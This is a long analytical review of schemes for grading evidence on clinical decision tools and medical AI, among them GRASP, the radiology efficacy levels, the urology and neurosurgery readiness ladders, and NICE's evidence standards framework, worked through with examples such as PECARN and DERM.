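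Even the top grade doesn't establish that a hospital should use any rule at all. Khalifa and Gallego cite research in which PECARN, CATCH and CHALICE had the potential to increase the number of scans, but little potential to detect additional serious injuries, compared with experienced and highly accurate emergency doctors. They also cite a 2019 analysis in which the three rules were no more cost-effective than usual care in some emergency departments. They didn't count that analysis towards the grades. If they had counted it against CHALICE, the studies of the rule's potential effect would have been split four to three in its favour instead of four to two. CHALICE would still have kept its B2 if all seven studies were in the same class.

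### The trial with clinicians

In March and April 2019, Khalifa and colleagues ran an online randomised trial to test whether GRASP helps people choose. They invited 3,282 professionals, mostly found through publications on emergency medicine and decision support, and received 194 valid responses (5.9%).

Each participant played the head of a busy emergency department and twice chose the best of five head-injury tools, once from a set for children and once from a set for adults. For one set, participants got a GRASP summary and the full report on each tool, while for the other they got basic information and the original papers on the tools' development. They could search the internet both times. Participants served as their own comparison, and the study randomised which set came with GRASP and which set came first.

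| | Without GRASP | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 53.7% | 88.1% |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.96 |
| Satisfaction with the decision (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.99 |
| Decision based on the information provided (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 4.10 |
| Decision based on guessing (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 1.98 |
| Median time | 2.2 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Time within which 90% finished | 12.4 minutes | 6.4 minutes |

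The improvement in correct choices is far too large to be chance. One children's tool and two adult tools counted as correct, so random picking would have scored 30% on average. Participants who were unfamiliar with head-injury tools scored 36% without GRASP, barely above chance, and 85% with it. Those who knew the tools scored 67% without GRASP. The trial's preprint, *Evaluating the Impact of Using GRASP Framework on Clinicians and Healthcare Professionals* (2019), lists among its hypotheses that GRASP would help unfamiliar participants catch up with those who knew the tools. But the researchers published the preprint after collecting the data and had not registered the trial, so outsiders can't confirm that the hypothesis came first.

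The fall in task time from 12.4 to 6.4 minutes was not statistically significant (P = 0.38). The test compared average times. The average saving was about seven and a half minutes, but plausible values ranged from 31 minutes saved to 16 minutes lost. The survey software recorded how long a page was open, including time participants spent elsewhere, which produced some extreme values. The typical participant saved less than half a minute with GRASP.

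GRASP scored 72.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. Khalifa and colleagues describe this score as very good. Of the 122 participants who commented on GRASP's usefulness, 108 found it useful. One critic thought it was too complicated, and another thought it was oversimplified.

### What counted as a correct choice

The definition of "correct" overlapped with the grades. Khalifa and colleagues told participants that the best tool was the one "most validated in the literature or implemented in clinical practice", which is very nearly what a GRASP grade measures. They also decided which tools met that description. In the children's set, the correct answer was PECARN, graded A2, and the other four options were graded B2, C1, C2 and C3, so participants could answer correctly by picking the highest grade.

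The comparison also favored GRASP. A paper on a tool's development can't include later validations, so participants without GRASP had to find these online or already know about them. Half of them decided within 2.2 minutes, which isn't long enough to read one of the papers, let alone five. Comparing GRASP with a systematic review or a good guideline would have been a stricter test.

PECARN may still have been the right answer. Nine studies had compared it with CHALICE and CATCH, and most rated it the best of the three, according to Khalifa and Gallego. But the trial measured how well a summary conveys which tool has the longest record of evaluation. That is useful, since many participants clearly didn't know. To test whether GRASP leads to better choices, researchers would need a standard independent of the grades, such as how accurately each tool predicts injuries in the chooser's own hospital.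 They would also need harder cases, such as two tools with the same grade, or a tool like the Centor score, which has a favourable usability study but disappointing trials. One participant suggested that GRASP "might be more helpful when the decision is less clear", which the trial didn't test.

In their main paper, Khalifa and colleagues wrote that GRASP itself could be considered a C3 technology because it had been validated only internally. By the same reasoning, the trial would move it up to phase B. Phase A would require evidence from people choosing tools for real hospitals.

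### Grading by conclusions

A more basic objection is that GRASP relies on researchers' own conclusions, and some researchers have a stake in the answer. PECARN's A2 grade depends on two favourable impact studies outweighing one unfavourable one. Shireen Atabaki, the first author of one of the favourable studies, also helped to develop PECARN. The study may be sound, but the protocol has no step for treating developers' conclusions about their own tools with more caution. If anything, it treats them with less, since the updated evidence summary counts the number of authors, dedicated support and the journal's impact factor among its signs of quality.

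Graders could instead weigh the measured results directly. In *GRADE concept paper 2*, Foroutan, Guyatt and Trivella set out concepts for judging how certain one can be about a model's calibration, given all of its validation studies together. For LACE, a grader would look at how far the predicted risks were from the observed rates in each hospital, regardless of how the researchers had described the result. This takes more work and is possible only where researchers have reported calibration, which they often haven't.

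Reporting only the highest phase also hides gaps in the evidence at lower phases. MEWS and PECARN are both graded A2, but PECARN has four favourable studies of potential effect and MEWS has none. Neither has a usability study. One remedy is to give several ratings instead of one code. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, rates each diagnostic task separately for level of evidence, consistency and clinical readiness. On scales like these, the Centor score's effect on prescribing would probably rate high for level of evidence and low for consistency, which is much more informative than a B1.

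Khalifa and colleagues answer such objections by pointing to the detailed report behind each grade, where users can look up the results and see which phases are empty. But they built GRASP because clinicians lack the time to appraise evidence. In their trial, half of the participants made their choice with GRASP in 1.8 minutes or less, with five reports in front of them. Most can't have read much beyond the summary. The reports are more likely to help guideline writers, who have longer to decide.

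### Missing and outdated evidence

Because a report can't include unpublished studies, unpublished failures tend to make grades too high. Khalifa and Gallego point out that hospitals may also be using some tools successfully without publishing their results, which would make those tools' grades too low. A reader can't tell whether the nine head-injury rules with no later published studies were never tried or were tried and abandoned.

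Grades also go out of date. Khalifa and Gallego searched the literature up to January 2019 and published in June, and they acknowledge that new evidence could change a grade while a paper is in press. If all of PECARN's impact studies were in the same class, just two more unfavourable ones would change the count from two to one in favour to three to two against, and the rule would drop from A2 to B2.

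Khalifa and colleagues propose putting the grades on a website, using automated or semi-automated methods to find and process new studies, and having professional organisations do the grading. In 2020 they still did the whole process by hand. Automated searching would handle the most tedious part, and a professional body could provide the staff to keep grades current. But someone would still have to decide whether each new study matches the tool's purpose, what type of study it is and whether its conclusion is favourable. The two trained graders disagreed about the Centor score and the Ottawa rule even though they both had all the papers.

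## Levels based on how far a tool's effect reaches

A scan helps a patient only if the machine produces a usable image, a radiologist sees something in it, a doctor acts on what the radiologist saw, and the action does some good. In 1991, long before GRASP, Fryback and Thornbury turned this chain of events into six levels for judging what diagnostic imaging contributes to patient care, ordered by how far its effect reaches. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) adapted the levels for AI in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, rewording the definitions and splitting the first level in two.

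| Level | What a study at this level examines | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1t, technical | Whether the software works reliably | Agreement between repeated runs, error rate |
| 1c, potential clinical | Whether the output could be of clinical use | Correlation with an existing method |
| 2, diagnostic accuracy | How accurate the software is on its own | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| 3, diagnostic thinking | What the software adds to the diagnosis | Radiologists' accuracy with and without it |
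| 4, therapeutic | Whether doctors manage patients differently | Changes in treatment or follow-up examinations |
| 5, patient outcome | Whether patients are better off | Quality of life, illness or survival |
| 6, societal | Whether the benefits justify the costs | Cost per quality-adjusted life year |

A quality-adjusted life year is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one.

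Software that looks for broken bones on X-rays shows the difference between levels 2 and 3. Pauling, Kanber and colleagues (2023), in *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, applied the levels to 21 products from 15 companies. In a level 2 study, one of these products, BoneView, had a sensitivity of 92.8% on 8,918 X-rays of adults when it worked alone at a setting that favours sensitivity. In a level 3 study, people read 480 examinations with and without BoneView, which raised their sensitivity from 64.8% to 75.2% and their specificity from 90.6% to 95.6%. The two studies used different X-rays, so one sensitivity can't simply be subtracted from the other, but readers evidently don't match a tool's sensitivity just by using it.

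### Why each level needs its own evidence

Reliable software can still be inaccurate. For example, a program might return the same volume each time it measures a lung nodule, even though that volume is 20% too high.

Accurate software can still add little to what doctors already know, as with the infection alert in the earlier example. Suppose 100 patients with a fracture come to an emergency department. The doctors find 90 of the fractures, and a tool working alone finds 93. If the doctors had already found 88 of the tool's 93, the tool can add at most five. It can also do harm when doctors accept its wrong marks. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists worse at reading mammograms.

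A better diagnosis may not change the treatment, since a doctor may strap up a broken little toe and a badly bruised one in the same way. When a tool does change treatment, the change can be large. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of outpatient decision support for urinary infections, covering 171,010 diagnoses, in which prescribing of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin fell by 80.5%. The bacteria were resistant to the prescribed antibiotic in 8.9% of cases, compared with 14.2% under standard care. This is level 4 evidence. Better-matched antibiotics ought to help patients, but level 5 would require measuring whether patients recovered sooner or fell seriously ill less often.

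In fertility treatment, an AI tool can perform well technically without being shown to help more patients have a baby. One AI system scans testicular samples for sperm roughly 1,800 times faster than a person can. Embryologists have used another during live procedures, with results comparable to those of senior colleagues. Liegertová and colleagues conclude that neither result establishes an improvement in fertilisation, implantation or live births.

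Breast screening has much better data. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Even in one of the largest trials of medical AI, the evidence for better detection is therefore stronger than the evidence for the later benefit of fewer cancers between screenings.

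Finally, a tool that helps patients may cost more than the benefit is worth. A product can also have level 6 evidence even though nobody has measured a patient outcome, because an economic analysis can take its inputs from a model. GRASP would count such modelling only as evidence of potential effect.

The order of the levels also suits imaging better than language-model assistants. Fan and colleagues cite two randomised trials of physicians with access to a language model. One found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning, while the other found better management reasoning (deciding what to do next). The trials were separate and used different tasks, but they raise the possibility that an assistant helps doctors choose a treatment without helping them reach the diagnosis. Such an effect would not fit easily into a hierarchy in which treatment improves because diagnosis improved.

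### What a level leaves out

A level describes what a study measured but not how well the researchers measured it. The level 3 evidence for FractureDetect comes from FDA documents on a study with 24 readers and 175 examinations. For SmartUrgences, another fracture tool, the level 3 evidence includes a white paper from the company that sells it, in which eight readers looked at 650 examinations and the senior radiologists' sensitivity rose from 93% to 95%. Pauling and colleagues accepted white papers but van Leeuwen and colleagues did not, so a product's level can depend on which documents a reviewer accepts.

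The levels also don't show whether a result was favourable. Van Leeuwen and colleagues sorted papers by the kind of efficacy they addressed, and their method includes no step for separating good results from bad ones. A trial in which patients did no better could therefore put a product at level 5, even though the definitions refer to what an article "demonstrates", which sounds as though only favourable results count. GRASP graders at least have to decide whether the evidence is favourable before they award a grade.

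A higher level is not always worth having. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that the level a product needs depends on its intended use. If software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, showing that it is accurate may be enough, and further trials might mainly raise the price. A company that wants health insurers to pay for its product may need a higher level.

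### Two counts of European radiology software

Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 AI products for radiology that had the CE mark by April 2020. They searched a medical database for each product and company, checked company websites and asked the companies for papers. They found none for 64 products. The other 36 had 237 papers in total, and 18 of those products had evidence at level 3 or above.

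Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the exercise for the 173 products on a public register in March 2023.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| No peer-reviewed evidence | 64% | 34% |
| Highest evidence at level 1 or 2 | 18% | 35% |
| Highest evidence at levels 3 to 6 | 18% | 31% |
| Papers found in each search | 237 | 421 |
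| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers with data from several countries | 15% | 11% |

The share of products with any evidence rose from 36% to 66% in three years, but the type of research behind them changed much less. More papers used data from several hospitals, which makes their results less dependent on one hospital's practices and equipment. Vendor-independent, prospective and multinational studies became slightly less common, though the declines are small enough to be chance. More than half of the new papers had some tie to the company selling the product.

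The mix of levels also changed little. Accuracy studies remained the most common kind, at 57% of the new papers compared with 65% before. Antonissen and colleagues report that papers at levels 3 to 6 went from 53 of 237 (22%) to 99 of 421 (24%). The original paper, however, gives 64 (27%) instead of 53, which would mean the share fell slightly. Neither count shows researchers shifting towards studies of effects on treatment and patients.

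Much of the improvement came from products getting older. Antonissen and colleagues followed 85 products that were in both counts. The share with evidence rose from 39% to 81%, and the share with evidence at levels 3 to 6 rose from 20% to 43%. Subtracting these products from the 2023 totals shows that about half of the 88 newer products had any evidence. About a fifth had evidence at levels 3 to 6, barely more than in the whole market in 2020. Companies seem to publish most of their evidence after they start selling, so a hospital that buys a new product can expect to find little.

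The follow-up of the 85 products also gives a slightly too favorable picture, because it leaves out products that were no longer on the market or in the register by 2023.

Brain imaging had the most products, but most had no evidence or only lower-level evidence. Chest imaging had the most products with evidence at levels 3 to 6. Antonissen and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because many brain tools measure volumes or outline structures, which makes an outcome study harder to design. This fits van Leeuwen and colleagues' point about measurement tools, and it means that a low level is less worrying in some fields than in others.

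Both counts cover only published research. Companies must submit clinical evidence to get a CE mark under the current European rules, but the public can't see it. The 34% without papers may therefore have evidence that buyers can't check. The search also ended in March 2023, before the main results of the Swedish mammography trial were published. Antonissen and colleagues point out that trials of this quality are still mostly in breast imaging.

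### Lung-nodule software and a country that requires it

The question of levels is urgent in lung cancer screening. Germany's 2024 screening regulation requires computer-assisted detection and volume measurement for every scan, so each participating centre has to choose a product.

*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 16 CE-marked products for lung nodules on the European market at the start of 2025. Six had no peer-reviewed evidence. The highest level of evidence was level 2 for two products, level 3 for seven and level 4 for one. Of the 60 studies, 42 measured accuracy, 15 measured what the software added to the radiologist's diagnosis, and one measured an effect on patient management. None measured patient outcomes or costs. Only four studies were prospective, and only 24 used scans from screening programmes. People in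 screening programmes mostly feel well, so a tool tested on hospital patients may perform differently on them.

A product's level doesn't show whether it can handle every part of the task. None of the 16 products was reported to detect cystic nodules or nodules inside the airways, although two of the four sets of recommendations that the review examined include guidance on managing them. A centre could buy the product with the best evidence and still need its radiologists to look for these nodules unaided.

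Kicky van Leeuwen, who worked on both radiology counts, said that German centres have little guidance on what level of evidence is enough, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* She considers it risky and inefficient for each hospital to build its own evaluation and purchasing process. For breast screening, the Netherlands is instead using central validation before anyone buys the software and structured quality control afterwards, though this delays large-scale use.

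### Six stages for urology

In 2026, reviewers in other fields built their own readiness scales. Liegertová and colleagues mapped 2,892 papers on AI in urology and male reproductive health, then used the studies closest to clinical practice to assign each of 16 uses of AI to one of six readiness stages.

| Stage | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A benchmark or proof of concept |
| 2 | Internal validation on past data |
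| 3 | External or multicentre validation |
| 4 | A test on current data in the intended setting, without any need for the output to affect care |
| 5 | Supervised use in live care, or a comparison of people with and without AI that finds a measurable effect on their work |
| 6 | Evidence on patients, services or costs strong enough to support decisions about routine use |

Stage 4 includes silent-mode evaluation, in which a tool runs on live local data without showing its output to clinicians. Outperforming doctors doesn't move a tool up to stage 5, because in practice doctors will use the tool rather than compete with it. One prostate MRI study compared AI with 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries, but under the rules even a comparison that large stays at the stage of the underlying validation. A study in which AI support raised readers' average AUC from 0.84 to 0.88 and cut their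 reading time by 21% is closer to what stage 5 requires.

None of the 16 uses reached stage 6. Liegertová and colleagues also sorted the uses into five groups, taking account of the likely value of the tool and the harm an error could do:

- Three were ready for hospitals to plan supervised use: help with reading prostate MRI, help with prostate pathology, and triage of suspected urinary infections.
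- Two were close behind, namely some systems for inspecting the bladder and the selection of sperm for fertility treatment.
- Seven were promising aids, such as the analysis of surgical video.
- Two had support only from individual examples outside the main body of papers.
- Two were exploratory or not ready.

The amount of research was a poor guide to readiness. The map included more papers on the kidney (537) than on any other topic, yet kidney radiomics, which predicts disease from fine patterns in scans, was one of the two uses in the last group. According to one assessment that Liegertová and colleagues cite, 57% of kidney radiomics studies relied on features that changed with how someone outlined the tumour or organ.

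Each stage on this ladder applies to a use of AI, not to a specific product. Prostate pathology ranks well partly because of Paige Prostate, a system that raised pathologists' sensitivity from 88.7% to 96.6% in a study of 610 biopsies. A hospital offered a different pathology product can't rely on that result. The placements are also judgements, which the four reviewers reached by consensus without measuring how often independent raters would agree. They want an outside panel to test the stages before anyone treats them as a reproducible scale.

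### Six rungs for neurosurgery

*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) places 1,063 studies of prediction models on a scale from T0 to T5.

| Rung | Definition | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Development only | 679 | 63.9% |
| T1 | External validation, including validation on later patients | 332 | 31.2% |
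| T2 | Release of something usable, such as a web calculator | 34 | 3.2% |
| T3 | Prospective clinical evaluation | 15 | 1.4% |
| T4 | Study of impact or implementation | 0 | 0% |
| T5 | Regulatory clearance or documented routine use | 3 | 0.3% |

About 95% of the studies stopped at T0 or T1. The share of models that stopped there is probably similar, because researchers in this field rarely return to models that already exist. Only two of the 1,063 studies were solely validations of an existing model.

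T2's position is odd because anyone can put a calculator on a website, and the definition doesn't require the model behind it to have passed external validation. An untested calculator could therefore outrank a model that performed well when tested in another country. Releasing a tool deserves credit because it makes the model easier for others to test, but it provides no new evidence of the model's accuracy.

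The levels also don't account for study quality. Ghimire and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in 962 studies and low in none. Even among the 51 studies that combined prospective or trial data with external validation, 82% had a high risk of bias. The main reasons across the review were weak validation and a failure to check calibration.

### Five settings for medical agents

Fan and colleagues reviewed 557 studies of medical AI agents. An agent is a system that works through a task in several steps, for instance by searching a patient's record, running other software on a scan and revising its plan in light of the result. They ordered the studies by the setting of the test:

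1. Static benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions.
2. Agent benchmarks, where the system uses tools or talks to simulated patients.
3. Real data from the past, such as old hospital records.
4. External evaluation, which covers data from elsewhere, independent expert assessment and studies with human readers.
5. Prospective tests in a working clinical setting.

The difference between the first two settings matters because an exam question contains all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to find out what to ask. In several of the studies that Fan and colleagues discuss, language models did worse when they had to get the information from a simulated patient.

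Fan and colleagues describe in words a distribution dominated by public benchmarks, simulations, past data and small expert assessments, with limited prospective testing. They also cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. Some of this is expected because agents are newer than image readers. But an agent may take many steps to reach an answer, and an early mistake can lead to a fluent but wrong conclusion. A test that scores only final answers can miss this.

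The fourth setting includes varied kinds of studies. A study in which two specialists mark an agent's answers to invented cases could qualify as independent expert assessment, and so rank above a test on thousands of real records. When a study fitted two neighbouring settings, the reviewers classified it by its main design and the overall strength of its evidence.

### What each ladder puts at the top

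| Scheme | Top position | How many reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy hierarchy | An economic analysis of costs and benefits | None of 16 lung-nodule products |
| Urology stages | Evidence on patients, services or costs that supports routine use | None of 16 uses |
| Neurosurgery ladder | Clearance or documented routine use | 3 of 1,063 studies |
| Agent settings | A prospective test in a clinical setting | Few of 557 studies |

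Frameworks differ widely in what their top level requires. Silent-mode evaluation counts as the highest setting in the framework for agents, alongside clinical trials, but only as stage 4 of 6 in the urology framework. The urology placement is more informative. Nobody acts on a silent tool's output, so the tool can't help or harm anyone, and a silent test can't show what will happen when staff start reading that output. Fan and colleagues warn that their higher settings establish neither effectiveness nor safety, which a reader would not guess from the phrase "the highest level of clinical validation" alone.

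Stage 6 of the urology ladder has the same weakness as GRASP's A1, because a tool can reach it with evidence on services or costs alone. The efficacy hierarchy puts patient outcomes and costs on separate levels, which helps a buyer who cares about one more than the other.

Only the neurosurgery ladder includes a regulator's decision, and it puts that decision above a study of impact. One argument for this order is that Ghimire and colleagues set out to track how far models have moved from the laboratory to the clinic, and routine use is the last stage. If every tool were shown to be useful in a trial before it spread, everything at T5 would already have passed T4. The four-phase ladder that Bürger and colleagues use also ends with routine use.

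The review's own figures don't fit an orderly progression through the levels, since three studies are at T5 and none is at T4. None of the 1,063 studies examined whether any of those three tools improved care. European radiology suggests that tools could often reach T5 without such evidence. All 100 products in the 2020 count had a CE mark, which permits sale in Europe. If that counts as regulatory clearance, all of them would qualify for T5, including the 64 without a peer-reviewed paper. A model that had reduced deaths in a randomised trial but had not yet gone to a regulator would rank below them all.

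Timing is also a problem, because impact studies often have to wait until a tool is in routine use, as they did for Wells' criteria and MEWS. Such tools reach T5 before T4, so a good impact study done after their introduction cannot raise their level.

T5 also combines regulatory clearance and routine use, which don't always occur together. A company may have clearance for a product that no hospital has bought, and a hospital may routinely use software that device law doesn't cover. Neither clearance nor routine use establishes whether patients benefit, so the ranking makes sense as a record of availability but not as a ranking of evidence. Readers who treat it as a ranking of evidence may trust tools that haven't been shown to help patients.

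A register could easily list a product's clearance and use separately from its level of evidence. BoneView's entry, for example, could give its FDA clearance and the more than 550 users its maker claims, then list its reader study at level 3. A hospital could then see that the study measured how well people spot fractures and did not measure how their patients fared.

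## Tiers that set the evidence a tool needs

A hospital can assign a medical AI tool to a required-evidence tier before anyone has studied it, because the tier depends on the tool's purpose and risk. The company can then look up which studies it ought to run. GRASP and readiness ladders place all untested tools at the bottom, while a tier scheme separates them by purpose and risk. An untested stroke detector and sleep diary would be in different tiers because the stroke detector could do much more harm.

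The main British example is NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018). *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) reports that NICE developed it with NHS England and other bodies. NHS staff can use the framework when deciding what to buy, and companies when deciding what to study. It covers apps, standalone software and programs that analyse data from scanners or sensors, but not software built into a device.

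### Three tiers and four groups

| Tier and group | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, usually with no measurable effect on an individual's health | Software for managing non-clinical staffing |
| B | Helps people communicate about health, keep a record of it or learn about it | Messaging app, symptom diary, general sleep advice |
| C, inform | Supplies information for a later decision, or personalised advice on healthy living | App that sends past blood pressure readings to a doctor |
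| C, drive | Helps staff to diagnose, treat or triage | Heart-rate analysis that helps a doctor diagnose an irregular heartbeat |
| C, diagnose | Gives a result that staff act on immediately or soon to detect a disease | Image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke |
| C, treat | Provides therapy | Phone software that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone |

The tiers originally had numbers. NICE switched to letters in 2021 so that people wouldn't confuse them with the categories used for CE marking.

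The four groups in tier C are based on the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's categories, but depend only on how much a tool's output matters. NICE adds the seriousness of the condition in a table of the device class each tool is likely to have under UK law, from class 1 (lowest risk) to class 3 (highest):

| Group | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
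| Inform | 1 | 1 | 2a |
| Drive | 1 | 2a | 2b |
| Diagnose | 2a | 2b | 3 |
| Treat | 2a | 2b | 3 |

The table is only a guide, since the class can also depend on who uses the tool and how closely professionals supervise it.

The boundaries between tiers can be hard to apply. *Application of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Evidence Standards*, a review of mobile tools for type 2 diabetes that used the old tier numbers, gives the example of a tool for improving diet and exercise. The same software could be in tier 2 for people without diabetes and tier 3 for people with it.

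### Classifying a skin cancer tool

DERM is an AI tool for patients whose GP has urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the mole or patch through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM suggests a diagnosis. If the result is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without seeing a dermatologist. If DERM suggests cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. An evaluator could classify DERM in five steps.

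1. DERM is standalone software that analyses images, so the framework covers it.
2. Triage software belongs in tier A only if it has no influence on care decisions or access to care. DERM influences both, which rules out tier A.
3. DERM isn't a messaging service, a diary or a source of general advice, which rules out tier B and leaves tier C.
4. The result leads directly to a discharge or a specialist review. This fits "diagnose" best. NICE lists triage systems based on patients' own data under "drive", but excludes tools whose output triggers action immediately or soon.
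5. A missed skin cancer can be fatal, so the condition is critical. A "diagnose" tool for a critical condition is likely to be in class 3.

DERM has a Class III CE mark, the highest class. But hospitals can also use it with a "second read", in which a health professional reviews the result before anyone acts on it. That use is closer to "drive", which the table puts in class 2b. The classification therefore depends on the hospital's procedures as well as the software.

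### Evidence of effectiveness

The framework has 21 standards, on topics ranging from data quality to environmental sustainability. Seventeen apply to all three tiers. Three more, on reliable health information, credibility with UK professionals and the protection of vulnerable users, apply only to tiers B and C. Standard 14, on effectiveness, applies only to tier C, and its requirements depend on the group.

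| Group | Evidence that can meet standard 14 |
|---|---|
| Inform | A real-world evaluation of the tool's usefulness, or an accuracy study |
| Drive | At least one high-quality study, which may measure accuracy, agreement with current tests or effects on care |
| Diagnose | At least one high-quality study, which may measure accuracy or agreement with current practice |
| Treat | At least one high-quality study that compares patients who get the tool with patients who get current NHS care, preferably at random |

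For diagnostic tools, NICE warns that "test accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical utility". It suggests linking accuracy results to research that shows what happens to patients after such a diagnosis, including research on other technologies. For example, if DERM finds the same melanomas as dermatologists, existing studies of melanoma treatment can show how finding them helps patients. The link is weaker if a tool finds different cases from the older test, such as very mild ones, because those patients may benefit less from treatment.

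NICE says only that accuracy results "may need to" have this link. A company selling a class 3 diagnostic tool could therefore argue that one good accuracy study is enough, while a company selling a class 3 treatment would have to show that patients improved. This makes some sense because a diagnosis helps patients through treatments that researchers have usually already tested. But an accurate alert can still change nothing, which an accuracy study would not show.

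NICE also accepts less uncertainty when a mistake could cause death or lasting disability. But it sets no minimum sensitivity or sample size, so two evaluators reading the same papers could reasonably disagree about whether a tool meets the standard.

### Pilots and silent-mode evaluation

Under Standard 15, which applies to all tiers, the company should provide real-world evidence that its tool has worked in a UK pilot. The evidence may include a statement from the pilot site that users accepted the tool, that it performed as expected, fitted into the service and caused no unintended harm, and that outcomes improved. Such a statement is weak evidence on its own, because the site chose the tool and may have had nothing to compare it with. For expensive or disruptive tools, NICE suggests larger or longer studies.

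For AI, the evidence may also include silent-mode evaluation. The hospital stores the tool's output without showing it to staff, then compares it with the patients' true diagnoses once these are known. This can show, before the tool affects anyone, whether local photographs are too blurred or local records too incomplete for the tool to work well.

Silent mode measures false alarms much faster than missed infections. At the hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the infection, 1,000 patients would be enough to show that most of the invented alert's alarms are false. But if the alert caught eight of the ten infections, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. After 5,000 patients and 50 infections, a measured sensitivity of 80% would still leave a range of 67% to 89%.

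The true diagnosis can also be hard to establish. Doctors don't normally biopsy a mole that looks harmless, so a cancer that both the tool and the dermatologist missed would count as a correct result unless the patient came back. Hospitals need to follow patients long enough to find such cases.

NHS England suggests that hospitals new to DERM start with a second read and move to autonomous use once they have confidence in it. As in silent mode, the tool's mistakes needn't reach patients. A second read also shows how staff respond to the output, which a silent test can't. But DERM's answer may sway the reviewer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

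### Software that keeps changing

Under standard 16, the company and the evaluator agree on a plan for measuring use and performance once the tool is in service. For AI and other software that may change, the plan can cover:

- how often the company expects to retrain or update the tool
- where the retraining data will come from and how the company will check their quality
- how to detect a decline in performance, including in particular groups of patients
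- whether anyone independent will review the changes
- when the company must report changes, and to whom

Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies*, argue that the framework is too static for software of this kind. They say it relies on clinical trials and fixed methods, makes too little use of real-world evidence and doesn't support continuous learning. Their main example is KardiaMobile, a portable heart monitor whose algorithms they say need continual updates. They propose an initial review of preliminary data, followed by continuous assessment as real-world data accumulate. They also want a "sandbox" where companies could refine tools under controlled conditions in real care settings. The article is a viewpoint and contains no new data.

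Much of the criticism doesn't apply to the current version of the NICE framework. NICE added adaptive algorithms to the framework in 2022, and standard 16 directly addresses retraining. Standard 15 covers real-world evidence for tools in every tier, and a company can meet standard 14 without a clinical trial unless its tool is a treatment.

Bahadori and colleagues have a stronger case about what happens after everyone has agreed on the plan. NICE expects a new evaluation if the tool's intended purpose changes. But a company could retrain a model every month for the same purpose, and standard 16 sets no point at which the original studies stop counting as evidence. A buyer who wanted such a limit would have to negotiate it. GRASP sets no such limit either.

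The framework has also changed slowly. NICE expected to review it every year and to update it after the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, had reformed its rules for software and AI. In May 2026, NICE still listed the August 2022 version as the latest. Standard 1, for example, is out of date, since it gives June 2023 as the end date for CE marking and hospitals are still using DERM with a CE mark. The MHRA's reforms are unfinished, since its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, consists of recommendations for future rules.

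More frequent updates would help, but Bahadori and colleagues also suggest adjusting the evidence standards as clinical data come in. That could make matters worse for companies, because a company halfway through a two-year study could no longer be sure what the study needed to show.

### A voluntary framework

No law requires the NHS to use the framework when it buys software. A company that meets all 21 standards can't claim that NICE has assessed or endorsed its product, or that a regulator has approved it. NICE designed the framework to work alongside medical device law, and standard 1 covers compliance with the safety and quality rules that apply to the product.

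The framework has more force when a funder or assessor adopts it. Otherwise, a buyer who finds a gap in the evidence can still buy the product. Health Technology Wales uses the framework to help judge whether a product is mature enough to appraise, and NHS England has built it into an award scheme for AI.

### Early use while evidence comes in

NICE has more influence when it makes a recommendation about a specific product. In its HealthTech manual, NICE (2025) distinguishes products for early use, those for routine use and those already in established use. Early-use guidance, previously called early value assessment, is for promising products that have regulatory approval but need more evidence.

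Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee considers whether the product could plausibly meet a need that the NHS isn't meeting, whether it could plausibly offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it now. There are three possible outcomes:

- The NHS can use the product, and pay for it from core funds, while the company generates further evidence.
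- The product needs more research first, and patients can get it only through company, research or other non-core funding.
- The NHS should not use it.

With the first outcome, the committee lists the questions that the new evidence must answer, normally within three years. NICE then decides whether to recommend routine use.

The 2022 framework has a matching set of 16 standards for programmes that collect evidence during a pilot or early deployment. This set leaves out the standards on effectiveness, real-world evidence and scalability, and both economic standards, but keeps standard 16. A company can therefore join such a programme before it has shown that its tool works, provided there is a plan for finding out whether it does.

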